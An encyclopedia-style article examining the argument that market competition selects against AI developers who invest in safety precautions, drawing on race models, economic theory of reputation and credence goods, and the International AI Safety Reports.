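# Market selection against cautious AI developers

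## What the selection argument says

Market selection against cautious AI developers is the hypothesis that developers that take more precautions against harm grow more slowly than less cautious rivals, and so come to hold a smaller share of the industry. It concerns frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train AI models among the most capable of their time. These companies differ in how much they spend or give up to lower the chance that their models do harm, whether through testing, safeguards and security or by delaying a release or turning away a customer. The economist Armen Alchian reasoned this way about firms in general in 1950, and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks later applied the reasoning to AI.

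If the argument is right, the good intentions of company leaders do not determine how careful the industry will be, even if every company's leaders have them. There are two rival accounts. In one, caution attracts enough customers to cover its cost. In the other, competition is weak enough that owners have money to spare, which they can spend on caution if they choose.

### The premises

The argument has four premises.

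1. Developers differ in how much precaution they take.
2. The differences persist long enough to affect results.
3. Precaution costs money or time, and the developer that pays for it does not earn the full cost back.
4. Customers and capital go to the developers that perform best.

These premises imply that less cautious developers make up a growing share of the industry, so the industry becomes less cautious even if no founder does.

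In an invented example, two developers start at equal size. One spends 20 percent of its budget on precaution and the other 5 percent, so the industry average is 12.5 percent. The first grows by half each year and the second doubles. After five years the second is about four times as large as the first, and the industry average has dropped to just under 8 percent, though neither company has changed its policy. Total spending on precaution has risen about twelvefold because both companies grew, so the industry is "less cautious" only in the sense that it takes less precaution for a given amount of business. That is the right measure if danger grows with the amount of AI in use, but a worse one for safety research that anyone can copy once somebody has paid for it.

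The first premise is the easiest to grant. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out how each company plans to manage the risks of stronger models, and they differ in the risks they cover and in what a developer must do when a model crosses a danger threshold. The report adds that most such measures remain voluntary. This bears on the second premise, because a developer that can rewrite its framework at will may not stay different from its rivals for long.

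The private return to precaution is what it earns the firm through sales, prices and avoided losses, minus its cost. The third premise is that this return is negative for the precautions that set careful developers apart from the rest. Anyone who thinks caution wins customers will reject this premise.

The fourth premise depends on how much it costs to stay at the frontier. According to Bengio and colleagues, the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if that trend continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A developer that falls behind with one model has less revenue to spend on the next and a weaker case to put to investors.

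The argument also depends on an unstated condition, that other things are equal. Customers and investors choose among whole companies, and a careful company may have better engineers or a better product. Anthropic, which presents itself as a developer committed to safety, reported a 1,300 percent rise in revenue over a year, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). That growth does not refute the third premise, since a less careful Anthropic might have grown faster still. A single company's results therefore cannot show how much caution disadvantages it.

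### Selection and incentive

Two different processes can make an industry less careful. Selection changes which firms do most of the business. Incentive changes what each firm is tempted to do. A little algebra separates them. Let *s* be a developer's share of the industry and *p* the part of its budget that goes to precaution. The industry average is the sum of *s* × *p* over all developers, and its change between two dates is

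change in average = sum of (*p* × change in *s*) + sum of (later *s* × change in *p*)

The first sum measures the effect of business moving between firms whose policies stay fixed, and the second measures the effect of firms changing their policies. In the invented example, the whole decline came from the first sum.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first report of the series, describes both processes. In the first, a developer has a strong incentive to skimp on tests if doing so could put it in the lead. In the second, which is the only one that involves selection, risk-taking tends to be rewarded where moving first brings a large advantage, and it may become prevalent "among surviving firms".

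Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, describes competitive pressure as how steeply a competitor's chance of winning rises with its investment in winning, while its rivals' investment stays the same. This slope is nearly flat for a developer so far ahead or behind that effort makes no difference, and it can be very steep when rivals are nearly even. As pressure rises, selection removes some competitors, and those that remain respond to the incentive by putting more into winning and less into everything else.

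A founder with firm principles can resist incentives to be less cautious, but those principles do not stop customers from leaving. Incentives work at once, even among identical firms, while selection needs real differences between firms and time for the results to add up. The mass market for AI chatbots dates only from late 2022.

Much of the formal work concerns incentives. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita of the University of Chicago and his co-authors model developers that trade safety against speed. He explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may sometimes want to be regulated, because a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. A common rule would also weaken selection by narrowing the cost differences that selection depends on.

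### How selection reaches a cautious firm

In the simplest case, the cautious firm delays a model for more tests, a rival releases first, and customers settle with the rival. The cautious firm then shrinks or fails. Even if it survives, growing more slowly than its rivals is enough to change the industry.

A second possibility is that the firm survives by changing its policy. The second sum in the algebra above includes this kind of change along with changes made simply for profit. An outsider will often struggle to tell whether a company cut its testing to survive or to make more money. In the first case, the company would have failed if it had refused to make the cut.

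Anthropic's position on slowing down shows how a careful developer's policy can depend on what its rivals do. The company would pause only if competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same, according to a personal blog post, Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi finds the same stance in the registration document that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before offering shares to the public. On his reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to rivals unless its models take over much of the work of building their successors. The State of AI relays a newspaper's interview with Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety and then left. Coxon described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect while competitors are moving ahead. These accounts are evidence that people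 in and around the company feel competitive pressure, but they don't document a safeguard that Anthropic dropped because of a rival.

In the third route, investors or a buyer can replace managers who put caution ahead of returns. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis cites Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter as a parallel. He says that even directors who thought Musk the wrong owner would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing such a high offer. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to refuse, because this legal form obliges the company to weigh a stated public purpose against profit.

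Anthropic has taken that form and added to it. Its *Form S-1* (2026) describes a structure in which a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board, while the seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. This will make it very hard for outside shareholders to remove the company's leaders. But it closes only this third route, because leaders who are secure in their posts may still lose customers, or loosen their own rules to keep them.

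### Whom precaution protects

Whether selection punishes precaution depends a good deal on who benefits from it.

Some precautions protect the customer, chiefly by making a product reliable or keeping data private. Bengio's 2025 report points out that a language model can pass the bar exam and still be unable to write an effective legal brief. A law firm has a reason to pay for a model whose developer has tested it on actual legal drafting and fixed the problems found, because this work saves the firm from embarrassment or worse.

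Other precautions protect the developer itself from lawsuits, break-ins and expensive repairs. In its IPO filing, quoted by The New Republic, Anthropic warns investors that it may discover a model's capabilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense". Testing before release lowers that risk. Security lowers the risk from hackers who want the company's models and business secrets, which Anthropic also lists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A developer that thinks only of profit would therefore pay for some testing and some security.

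The remaining kind protects outsiders, people who neither made the model nor bought it. They can be harmed by misuse, such as when someone uses a model to commit a crime, and by loss of control, when a model acts outside the limits its developer set. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A company that buys an AI system to process invoices benefits from those safeguards only as much as everyone else does, and it would benefit just as much if it bought from a competitor that has none. It may even lose a little if a filter blocks a legitimate request.

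The groups overlap, since security that keeps thieves from stealing a model protects both the developer's investment and the thieves' later victims. Courts can also move a harm from one group to another, because a developer that must compensate outsiders has a selfish reason to protect them. But a company cannot pay damages beyond what it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does not reflect the worst outcomes. An article in Lawfare lists this "judgment-proof problem" among the causes of too little spending on safety. Insurance may not fill the gap. Anthropic tells investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026).

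### Externality, credence quality and residual safety

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. When a model produces a fake intimate image of someone, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that the price of the model does not include. Bengio and colleagues use this example to explain why companies may have too little reason to reduce harm. Protecting outsiders is a positive externality, so buyers have little reason to pay for it.

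Developers can also go unpaid for protecting their customers, in this case because safety can be a credence quality, one that buyers cannot verify even after using the product. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. A buyer who compared scores would have seen little difference, and a patient who took the advice might never learn that it was bad. Developers see the problems that arise in training and the results of internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves. A careful developer cannot charge more for its care if buyers cannot tell it from one that only sounds careful.

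Dafoe proposes using the word "safety" only for residual safety, the part that does not contribute to performance or help a firm compete. A chatbot that gives correct answers is safer and also sells better, so its accuracy does not count as safety in this sense. Residual safety includes most protection for outsiders and any safety that customers want but cannot check.

Dafoe thinks a race can erode safety even without externalities, though he grants that they can make it much worse. One might object that if an AI disaster could hurt only developers and their customers, competition would supply about as much safety as those people were willing to pay for. But in an auction where every bidder must pay its own bid, win or lose, bidders spend resources that they would all have preferred to keep. Each competitor in a race may likewise accept danger to itself because the others do.

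His definition makes the third premise look stronger than anyone has shown it to be. He counts as safety only what does not help a firm compete, so it is true by definition that competition does not reward it. It is still unclear how much of safety fits that definition. The answer depends on what customers can check, which harms courts will make firms pay for, and how much of the danger falls on third parties.

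### The International AI Safety Reports on competition

The two reports are the closest thing to an agreed expert view. They came out of the AI safety summit that governments held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and about 30 countries nominated advisers to each report.

The 2025 report begins with the high cost of training a model and the low cost of running it. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost an estimated $40 million, while answering a single query costs perhaps a few cents. A developer with a slightly better model can therefore serve many customers cheaply and leave little business for the runner-up. Bengio cites theory and studies of other industries as evidence that firms tend to spend too little on safety in highly competitive markets of this kind, where each new user also makes the product more valuable to others. For example, early airlines with thin margins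 sometimes cut corners on safety procedures. The report counts general-purpose AI among these markets. Its comparison with social media seems loose on one point, since people join a social network because their friends are there and have less reason to choose a chatbot that way.

The report acknowledges that studies of safety investment in the AI market, which would provide direct evidence, are "currently lacking". It also says that, over a longer period, damage to trust and reputation might give developers a stronger reason to invest in safety than short-term competition gives them to skimp on it.

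A year later Bengio and colleagues cautiously argued that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages" against firms that put speed first, and that a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less careful competitors. They added that governments may hesitate to impose safety measures that slow their own industry if other countries do not follow. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the evidence on whether these work in the long run is limited.

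Both reports thus support the argument as economic reasoning, backed mainly by evidence from other industries. A direct test would follow several developers over several years and compare what each spent on precaution with how fast it grew afterwards, controlling for the quality of its models. Outsiders would need the developers' own records to do this, but according to the 2026 report, commercial considerations often make it difficult for companies to share how they develop their models and assess the risks.

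## The case that competition removes cautious developers

Armen Alchian set out the reasoning behind the selection argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Economists usually assumed that firms maximise profit, and critics objected that no manager knows enough about the future to do that. Alchian replied that economists did not need the assumption. Firms try different things for different reasons, and the ones that make a profit stay in business. An economist who knows the conditions in a market can therefore predict what the surviving firms will be like without knowing what anyone intended.

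He compared firms to travellers who each pick a road out of Chicago at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They look far-sighted but were lucky. If the petrol stations move to another road, traffic shifts too, although no driver has changed route. On this view, a founder's concern for safety is like a choice of road. It may be sincere and even wise, but the company lasts only if it attracts enough money from customers and investors.

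Milton Friedman used the same idea in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) to defend the assumption that firms act as if they maximised profit. A manager may decide by habit or hunch. If the result is close to what a profit-maximiser would have done, the firm prospers and can expand. Otherwise, it loses money and survives only while outsiders fund it. AI developers have relied heavily on outside money, so a rich backer who cared about safety could keep an unprofitable one going for years, though the developer would need more money from that backer for every new model.

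Alchian held that firms must make a profit to survive, whereas Friedman held that they must make the largest profit possible. By Alchian's standard, a developer could survive even if caution reduced its profits. The argument that competition removes cautious developers therefore requires competition strong enough to leave firms little profit beyond what they need to survive. Critics of both men doubt that competition is that strong.

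### From firms to AI developers

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, and AI developers seem to meet them, provided that their differences in precaution last.

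Hendrycks, however, applies selection mainly to AI agents, and treats companies as part of the environment in which agents spread or die out. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. The second agent will tend to earn more for its owner, and other companies will copy it. He expects companies that hold back from handing decisions to AI to be "outcompeted", and some developers to take shortcuts on safety even if others behave responsibly. Safer models bring some economic reward, he says, but the reward for performance outweighs it.

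His evidence is the history of the technology. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect, whereas developers of recent language models have discovered some of the models' abilities only after release. This history shows the field giving up transparency for performance, but it compares one kind of AI with another and includes no example of a careful company losing business to a careless one.

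Hendrycks also cites the Price equation, a general formula for how a trait's average changes in a population. Applied to developers, its selection term is

change in average precaution = cov(*w*, *p*) / average *w*

where *w* is the multiple by which a developer grows in a year, *p* is the part of its budget that goes to precaution, and larger developers count for more in proportion to their share of the industry. This is the first of the two sums in the algebra given earlier, in another form. The covariance is negative when developers that spend more on precaution tend to grow more slowly. It doesn't matter why they do. If cautious founders happened to be poor salesmen, the industry would become less cautious even if precaution itself cost nothing.

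David Sacks, an investor who later became a White House adviser on AI, applied the idea to companies. In June 2024, on the *All-In* podcast, which he co-hosts, he said that companies that cared more about safety than their rivals did would lose the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. He called this a "Darwinian effect" and thought it might be tragic. He gave no deadline, and it is unclear whether a company that stays in business, or even does well, but falls behind its rivals would count as having lost.

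### How fast a cautious developer loses ground

Suppose two developers start with equal revenue. One triples its revenue every year. The other takes more precautions and multiplies its revenue by 2.7, so each year it loses a tenth of its size relative to its rival. After *t* years its share of their combined revenue is

0.9<sup>*t*</sup> / (1 + 0.9<sup>*t*</sup>)

The cautious developer's share falls to about 37 percent after five years, 26 percent after ten, and 10 percent after 21. Nobody can keep up such growth for long, since ten years of tripling would multiply revenue by 59,000. But the shares depend only on the ratio between the two growth multiples, so yearly growth of 30 percent against 17 percent produces the same result.

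After five years, the cautious developer in this example earns more than 140 times what it earned at the start, can pay for far more safety research than before, and still has more than a third of the market. To support Sacks's prediction, the argument must also include something that turns a modest gap into a large one.

Competition could remove cautious developers in a winner-take-most market like the one Bengio's 2025 report describes, where a slightly better model leaves little business for the runner-up. In that case, an estimate that caution reduces a developer's growth by 10 percent would be much too low.

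Investors favoring the leader has a similar effect, but it builds up over time. Suppose investors notice the cautious developer falling behind and give it less money each year. Its growth multiple is 10 percent below its rival's in the first year, and the gap widens by 10 percentage points a year, reaching 50 percent in the fifth. Its share after five years is then 13 percent, not 37. Its revenue still grows by half in the final year, which would be excellent in almost any other industry.

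The rising cost of leading models makes the cautious developer's position worse. Suppose a leading model costs each developer 30 percent of its yearly revenue at first and that the cost rises about 3.5-fold a year, the rate Bengio and colleagues report for the years since 2020. If revenue grows at the original rates of 3.0-fold a year for the faster developer and 2.7-fold for the cautious one, after five years the model costs the faster developer 65 percent of its revenue and the cautious one 110 percent. Despite its large revenue growth, the cautious developer can no longer pay for a leading model from its own sales.

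This is probably the best answer to the objection that a slower-growing company is still growing, but it depends on costs growing faster than both companies' revenue. If costs rose only 2.5-fold a year, they would take up a shrinking share of both companies' revenue, and the cautious developer could stay at the frontier indefinitely.

### Why rare disasters do not correct the market

Careless companies should have more disasters than cautious ones, but this may not offset their competitive advantage. If disasters are rare, most careless companies will not have had one yet. Suppose a reckless developer has a 2 percent chance of ruin each year. Its chance of lasting ten years is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82 percent. With five such developers whose risks are independent, the chance that all of them survive is about 60 percent over five years and 36 percent over ten.

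If five fast-growing companies are lucky enough to go a decade without a serious accident, a cautious competitor that spent heavily on safety has only the same record to show investors. Its precautions look like waste until a disaster happens. Boeing and Volkswagen, for example, both sold their products in large numbers before they suffered the consequences of their shortcuts.

Better information about the odds might not help the cautious developer. With a 2 percent chance of ruin, the reckless developer's expected growth multiple is 3.0 × 0.98, or 2.94, which is still higher than the cautious developer's 2.7. The two strategies break even at a 10 percent chance of ruin a year, a rate at which only about a third of reckless companies would last ten years. Below that rate, an investor who can spread money over several developers and cares only about the average return would do better backing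 the reckless ones.

Ruin somewhat slows the cautious companies' loss of revenue share. In a large industry that starts out half cautious and half reckless, the cautious companies would hold about 30 percent of revenue after ten years, compared with 26 percent if no company were ever ruined.

Even this result assumes that only the company that took the risk is ruined. Careful companies would not gain a larger share from a catastrophe that destroyed them along with the careless ones, or from an accident that led governments to close the whole industry. So careful companies may benefit least from their caution in the worst outcomes, which many of their precautions are mainly meant to prevent.

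### The cost of delay

Precautions take time as well as money. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists what a company can gain by being first. Customers may find it awkward to switch later, and the company gets first pick of scarce chips, data and researchers. If a new model would lead the field for only two months, an extra month of testing would use up half of that lead.

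The three, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, present their analysis as one of pessimistic scenarios, in which being first is worth at least a moderate amount. They acknowledge that a company that enters second can learn from the leader's research and face fewer surprises from customers and regulators, and that some studies have found these advantages often outweigh those of moving first.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pressure of such a race mathematically. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's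 success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε*se*/*µ*. It also brings an expected loss of ε/*n*, because the team wins one race in *n* and then faces an extra ε chance of disaster. In equilibrium, when no team can do better by changing its own safety alone, the gain equals the loss. This gives

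*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

or complete safety if the right-hand side is 1 or more.

In the formula, extra teams make the race more dangerous. A team that is one of many rarely wins, so it rarely suffers the consequences of its own recklessness, while its gain from cutting safety stays the same. Safety is greater when *µ* is large, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little from cutting safety. Lower enmity between teams also increases safety.

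More surprisingly, knowledge increases the chance of disaster. The table shows this chance, calculated from the model's formulas, when *µ* is 2 and *e* is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team will cut safety to stay in contention if it knows it is weak, or to keep its lead if it knows a rival is close behind. AI developers publish test scores for most new models, so the bottom row is closest to their situation.

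There are exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra competitors can make the race slightly safer. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *µ* at 4 and *e* at one half, the chance of disaster drops from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five. When both *µ* and *e* are low, it can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

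Every team in this model is willing to cut safety, so the model describes incentives rather than selection. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a team that refuses, but their assumptions are enough to calculate how one would fare. Suppose there are two teams, each of which knows neither its own capability nor the other's, and *µ* and *e* are both 1. In equilibrium each team chooses a safety of one half, and half of all races end in disaster. If one team instead insists on complete safety while the other stays at one half, the cautious team wins only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster falls only from 50 to 44 percent. This is roughly the outcome a well-meaning founder would face if the selection argument is right.

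If the rival knows about the refusal and believes it, it needs to take less risk to win, and its best choice is a safety of about 0.82. The chance of disaster then falls to 12 percent, although the principled team still loses two races in three. A founder's firm refusal may therefore reduce the danger even when the team loses, provided that there are few competitors and they are paying attention.

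The model also has a single finishing line and a disaster that is equally bad for every firm. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that every firm's payoff is zero if the disaster happens. Real developers may be in a race without an end, each trying to stay ahead from one AI model to the next. Askell and colleagues think such a race could still erode safety, especially if the gaps between companies are small.

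Companies normally put off an irreversible investment when a mistake would be very costly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a theoretical paper from 2025, finds that when a catastrophe would hit every competitor, this restraint can disappear if the winner gains a large advantage. A company that waits will suffer anyway if its rival causes the disaster, so making the disaster bigger gives it no extra reason to wait.

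*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) reports that the typical result of AI race models is that companies compete by sacrificing safety. That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models assume that a company must give up some performance or speed to be safer. They show what follows if this trade-off exists, but cannot show how large it is in practice.

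### Why drug makers do not race to the bottom

Drug companies also benefit from speed, yet they do not compete by skipping safety work until their medicines are barely fit to sell. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that drug makers bear more of the cost of their own safety failures. In their account, regulation, the industry's own rules, lawsuits and lost sales together raise the minimum level of safety to one that regulators and consumers generally accept.

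Regulation can remove the disadvantage of being careful. A company cannot sell a new medicine without evidence from trials, so one that runs proper trials does not lose the market to a rival that skips them. The trials are still slow and expensive, but rivals have to run them too. In the growth example, a similar rule would close the gap between 3.0 and 2.7 because both companies would have to bear the expense.

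Askell and colleagues judged in 2019 that each of these forces was weaker for AI. They cited externalities and buyers' difficulty in checking safety, and added that developers themselves often could not assess a complex model and that few laws were aimed at AI. Regulators would also need a detailed understanding of the technology to write good rules, and companies could move abroad to escape strict ones.

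The comparison limits the selection argument to industries where careless companies can leave others to pay for the damage. It is less reassuring for a founder who wants to do more than the rules require. A drug maker that ran twice as many trials as the regulator required would again have higher costs than its rivals, and this explanation includes nothing that would protect it.

To examine a worst case, Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit. They actually expect other motives, including employees' concern for the public, to push mostly towards responsible development. By Alchian's reasoning, the worst case is more likely than this expectation suggests, because the market may select against companies that act on such motives.

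### What people do in a simulated race

The race models assume that competitors calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people actually behave. Its game resembles the earlier theoretical model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where safe developers give up some payoff and move more slowly than unsafe developers, who run a personal risk.

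The researchers recruited people online, paired them up and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant represented a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Smaller payments in each round also favoured Unsafe.

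But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might lose everything earned in the game to a setback. The risk rose in proportion to the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

In the 90 percent group, both players would have been better off if they could have trusted each other to play Safe. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7. But each player had a reason to choose Unsafe. A player who stayed Safe against a rival who never did could expect only about 5 units, and a player whose rival always chose Safe could win the whole prize with a single Unsafe choice, at a 10 percent risk.

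From the second round onwards, participants chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 and 56.4 percent when it was 90. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that participants would be more cautious at 90 percent than at 60, and that their willingness to take risks in a separate gamble would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group later. Its higher rate of Unsafe choices is weak evidence of recklessness, because at that risk two players who always chose Unsafe had a slightly higher expected payoff than two who always chose Safe.

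In analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, the best predictor of a participant's choice was the rival's previous choice. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen it. Because each move in the game depends on everything before it, this correlation does not prove that the rival's move caused the response.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was the opposite, with those who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

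Online volunteers playing for a few pounds are in a very different position from the board of an AI company, and no company in the game lost customers or went out of business. The experiment is therefore evidence about incentives, and it suggests that a careless rival can change a careful competitor's behaviour before that competitor loses any business. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes similar races between language models, but the results are exploratory, and presenting the game in a different but equivalent way could change how the models played.

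Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated selection in a population of players who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. With strong selection and a maximum risk of 10 percent, always choosing Unsafe came to dominate. At 60 percent, the most successful strategy was to open with Unsafe and then copy the rival. At 90 percent, it was to open with Safe and then copy the rival. The simulation matched the participants' choices best when selection was very weak and players often switched strategy at random, so it is a better guide to the logic of selection than to human behaviour.

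In that simulation, the player who took the risk bears the whole setback, yet selection favours a cautious opening only when the setback is very likely. An AI developer whose model harms outsiders faces a weaker deterrent, unless a court or regulator makes it pay for the harm.

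## The case that caution wins customers

People who think caution wins customers can accept that markets select among developers. They disagree about the direction. If buyers prefer careful developers, the process Alchian described will make the industry more careful, whatever its founders want. A precaution survives competition when

profit on added sales + gain from higher prices + losses avoided ≥ cost of the precaution

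Precaution must earn the developer at least as much as it costs. A developer pays for most testing before it sees any benefit, so gains that arrive years later count for less.

### Two safeguards compared

Suppose a developer has a million users who each pay $100 a year and cost $60 to serve. It is considering two safeguards that would each cost $5 million a year. One is a programme that tests the model's legal drafting, and the other is a filter that stops the model from helping anyone make biological weapons.

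The tests attract 50,000 more users, let the developer charge everyone $3 more, and save $1 million in refunds and lawsuits. The filter attracts no new users and drives away 5,000 whose legitimate requests it blocks. The filter also halves the yearly chance of a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The developer is worth $1 billion, so that is the most it can lose.

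| $ million a year | Legal drafting tests | Weapons filter |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on added sales | 2.00 | −0.20 |
| Gain from higher prices | 3.15 | 0 |
| Losses avoided | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Cost | −5.00 | −5.00 |
| Private return | 1.15 | −4.70 |

The filter prevents an average of $50 million of damage a year, ten times its cost, but the developer still loses money on it. Tougher courts would not help, because in the table a disaster already ruins the company. The filter would pay for itself only if the developer had about $10.4 billion to lose.

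The legal tests are profitable, but they give a well-meaning founder little advantage, since a competitor who cared only about money would run them too. Customers can therefore make a whole industry careful about legal drafting without favouring the founder with better motives. Only sales and survey data can show which precautions businesses pay for. A principled founder might still have an edge where buyers cannot inspect the product and have to trust the seller.

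### Why a seller keeps its promises

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked what keeps a seller honest when no court enforces its promises and its managers don't value honesty for itself. In their model, buyers learn a product's quality only after paying for it, but they then tell all other buyers at no cost. No one trusts a seller again after it cheats.

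Even if all buyers hear about bad quality, that is not enough to keep firms honest. Perfect competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, so an honest firm earns no extra profit from future sales and loses nothing when its customers leave. It would make more money by cutting quality, selling one batch at the full price and closing. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more quality than they can check in advance.

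The remedy is a price above cost. This premium keeps a firm honest if the future profits it would lose by cheating are worth more than the one-time gain. In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, Shapiro (1980) calculates the smallest premium that works by multiplying the interest rate per period by the saving from low quality.

Suppose a careful AI service costs $30 a month per user to provide, a careless one costs $20, and the interest rate is 1 percent a month. At a price of $30, an honest developer earns nothing, while a cheat that sells the careless service as careful makes $10 per user in the one month before anyone notices. At $30.10, the honest developer earns 10 cents per user every month. That stream of profit, including the current month's, is worth $10.10 today, the same as the cheat would make in its one month. At any higher price, the honest developer makes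 more than the cheat.

Klein and Leffler liken the premium to "protection money". They also account for a firm that cheats and uses its low costs to sell more. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a high enough price still deters cheating unless the firm could increase its output by more than 20 times what it would sell honestly.

A premium would normally attract new firms that undercut it. In this market, buyers distrust a low price, so firms compete by spending the premium on things that would become worthless if they cheated, such as advertising, a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. Buyers can see that the firm has spent money it would lose by cheating. A developer that has spent years building a reputation for safety has made the same kind of investment, since the reputation would be worth little after customers learned of a serious lapse.

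A firm that expects its sales to grow has more to lose by cheating, so a smaller premium will keep it honest, and AI developers have grown very fast. But the premium stops working if everyone knows when the firm will stop selling. In its last period the firm has no future sales to protect, so it will cheat. Buyers know this and won't pay for quality in that period, so the firm has nothing to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

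A premium can still work if nobody knows when the end will come. But a developer that expects to win a decisive race, like the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model, has less reason to care about repeat customers as the finish line gets closer.

### Qualities that buyers cannot check

The argument so far assumes that buyers find out how careful a developer is. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for products that buyers may be unable to judge. Economists have since used it to mean either that buyers can tell whether a product worked but not whether they needed it, as with many car repairs, or that they cannot judge its quality even afterwards, as with tuna sold as dolphin-safe. A developer's care in testing for rare dangers fits the second meaning better.

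Shapiro's paper covers qualities that are hard to detect after purchase, and his own example is safety features. If *r* is the interest rate per period and *d* is the chance that buyers notice a cheat in any one period, then

premium = (*r* / *d*) × saving from low quality

With the same costs as before, the premium grows quickly as cheating becomes harder to notice.

| Chance that buyers notice in a given month | Premium | Price |
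|---|---|---|
| Certain | $0.10 | $30.10 |
| 1 in 10 | $1 | $31 |
| 1 in 100 | $10 | $40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 | $130 |

Few people would pay $130 for a service that costs $30 to provide, even if the high price guaranteed its quality. They would buy the careless version for $20, and the careful one would disappear even though everyone in the market behaved sensibly. If buyers could never notice carelessness, no premium would be large enough to guarantee quality.

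By the same formula, an auditor who raised the monthly chance of exposure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 would cut the necessary premium from $100 to $1, which would leave plenty of money to pay the auditor. If a legal minimum standard banned any service that cost less than $25 to provide, cheating would save only $5, and every premium in the table would halve.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011), an experiment with 936 participants, suggests that information alone may have less effect than this arithmetic implies. Sellers chose between a cheap and an expensive treatment for customers who did not know which one they needed. The researchers switched four conditions on and off in every combination.

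- Under liability, the seller had to provide a treatment that solved the customer's problem.
- Under verifiability, the seller could charge only for the treatment it had actually provided.
- Under reputation, customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- Under competition, customers could choose among several sellers.

In theory, either liability or verifiability would be enough to make the market efficient. In practice, liability had a crucial effect and verifiability had at most a minor one. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers often provided treatments that were too weak.

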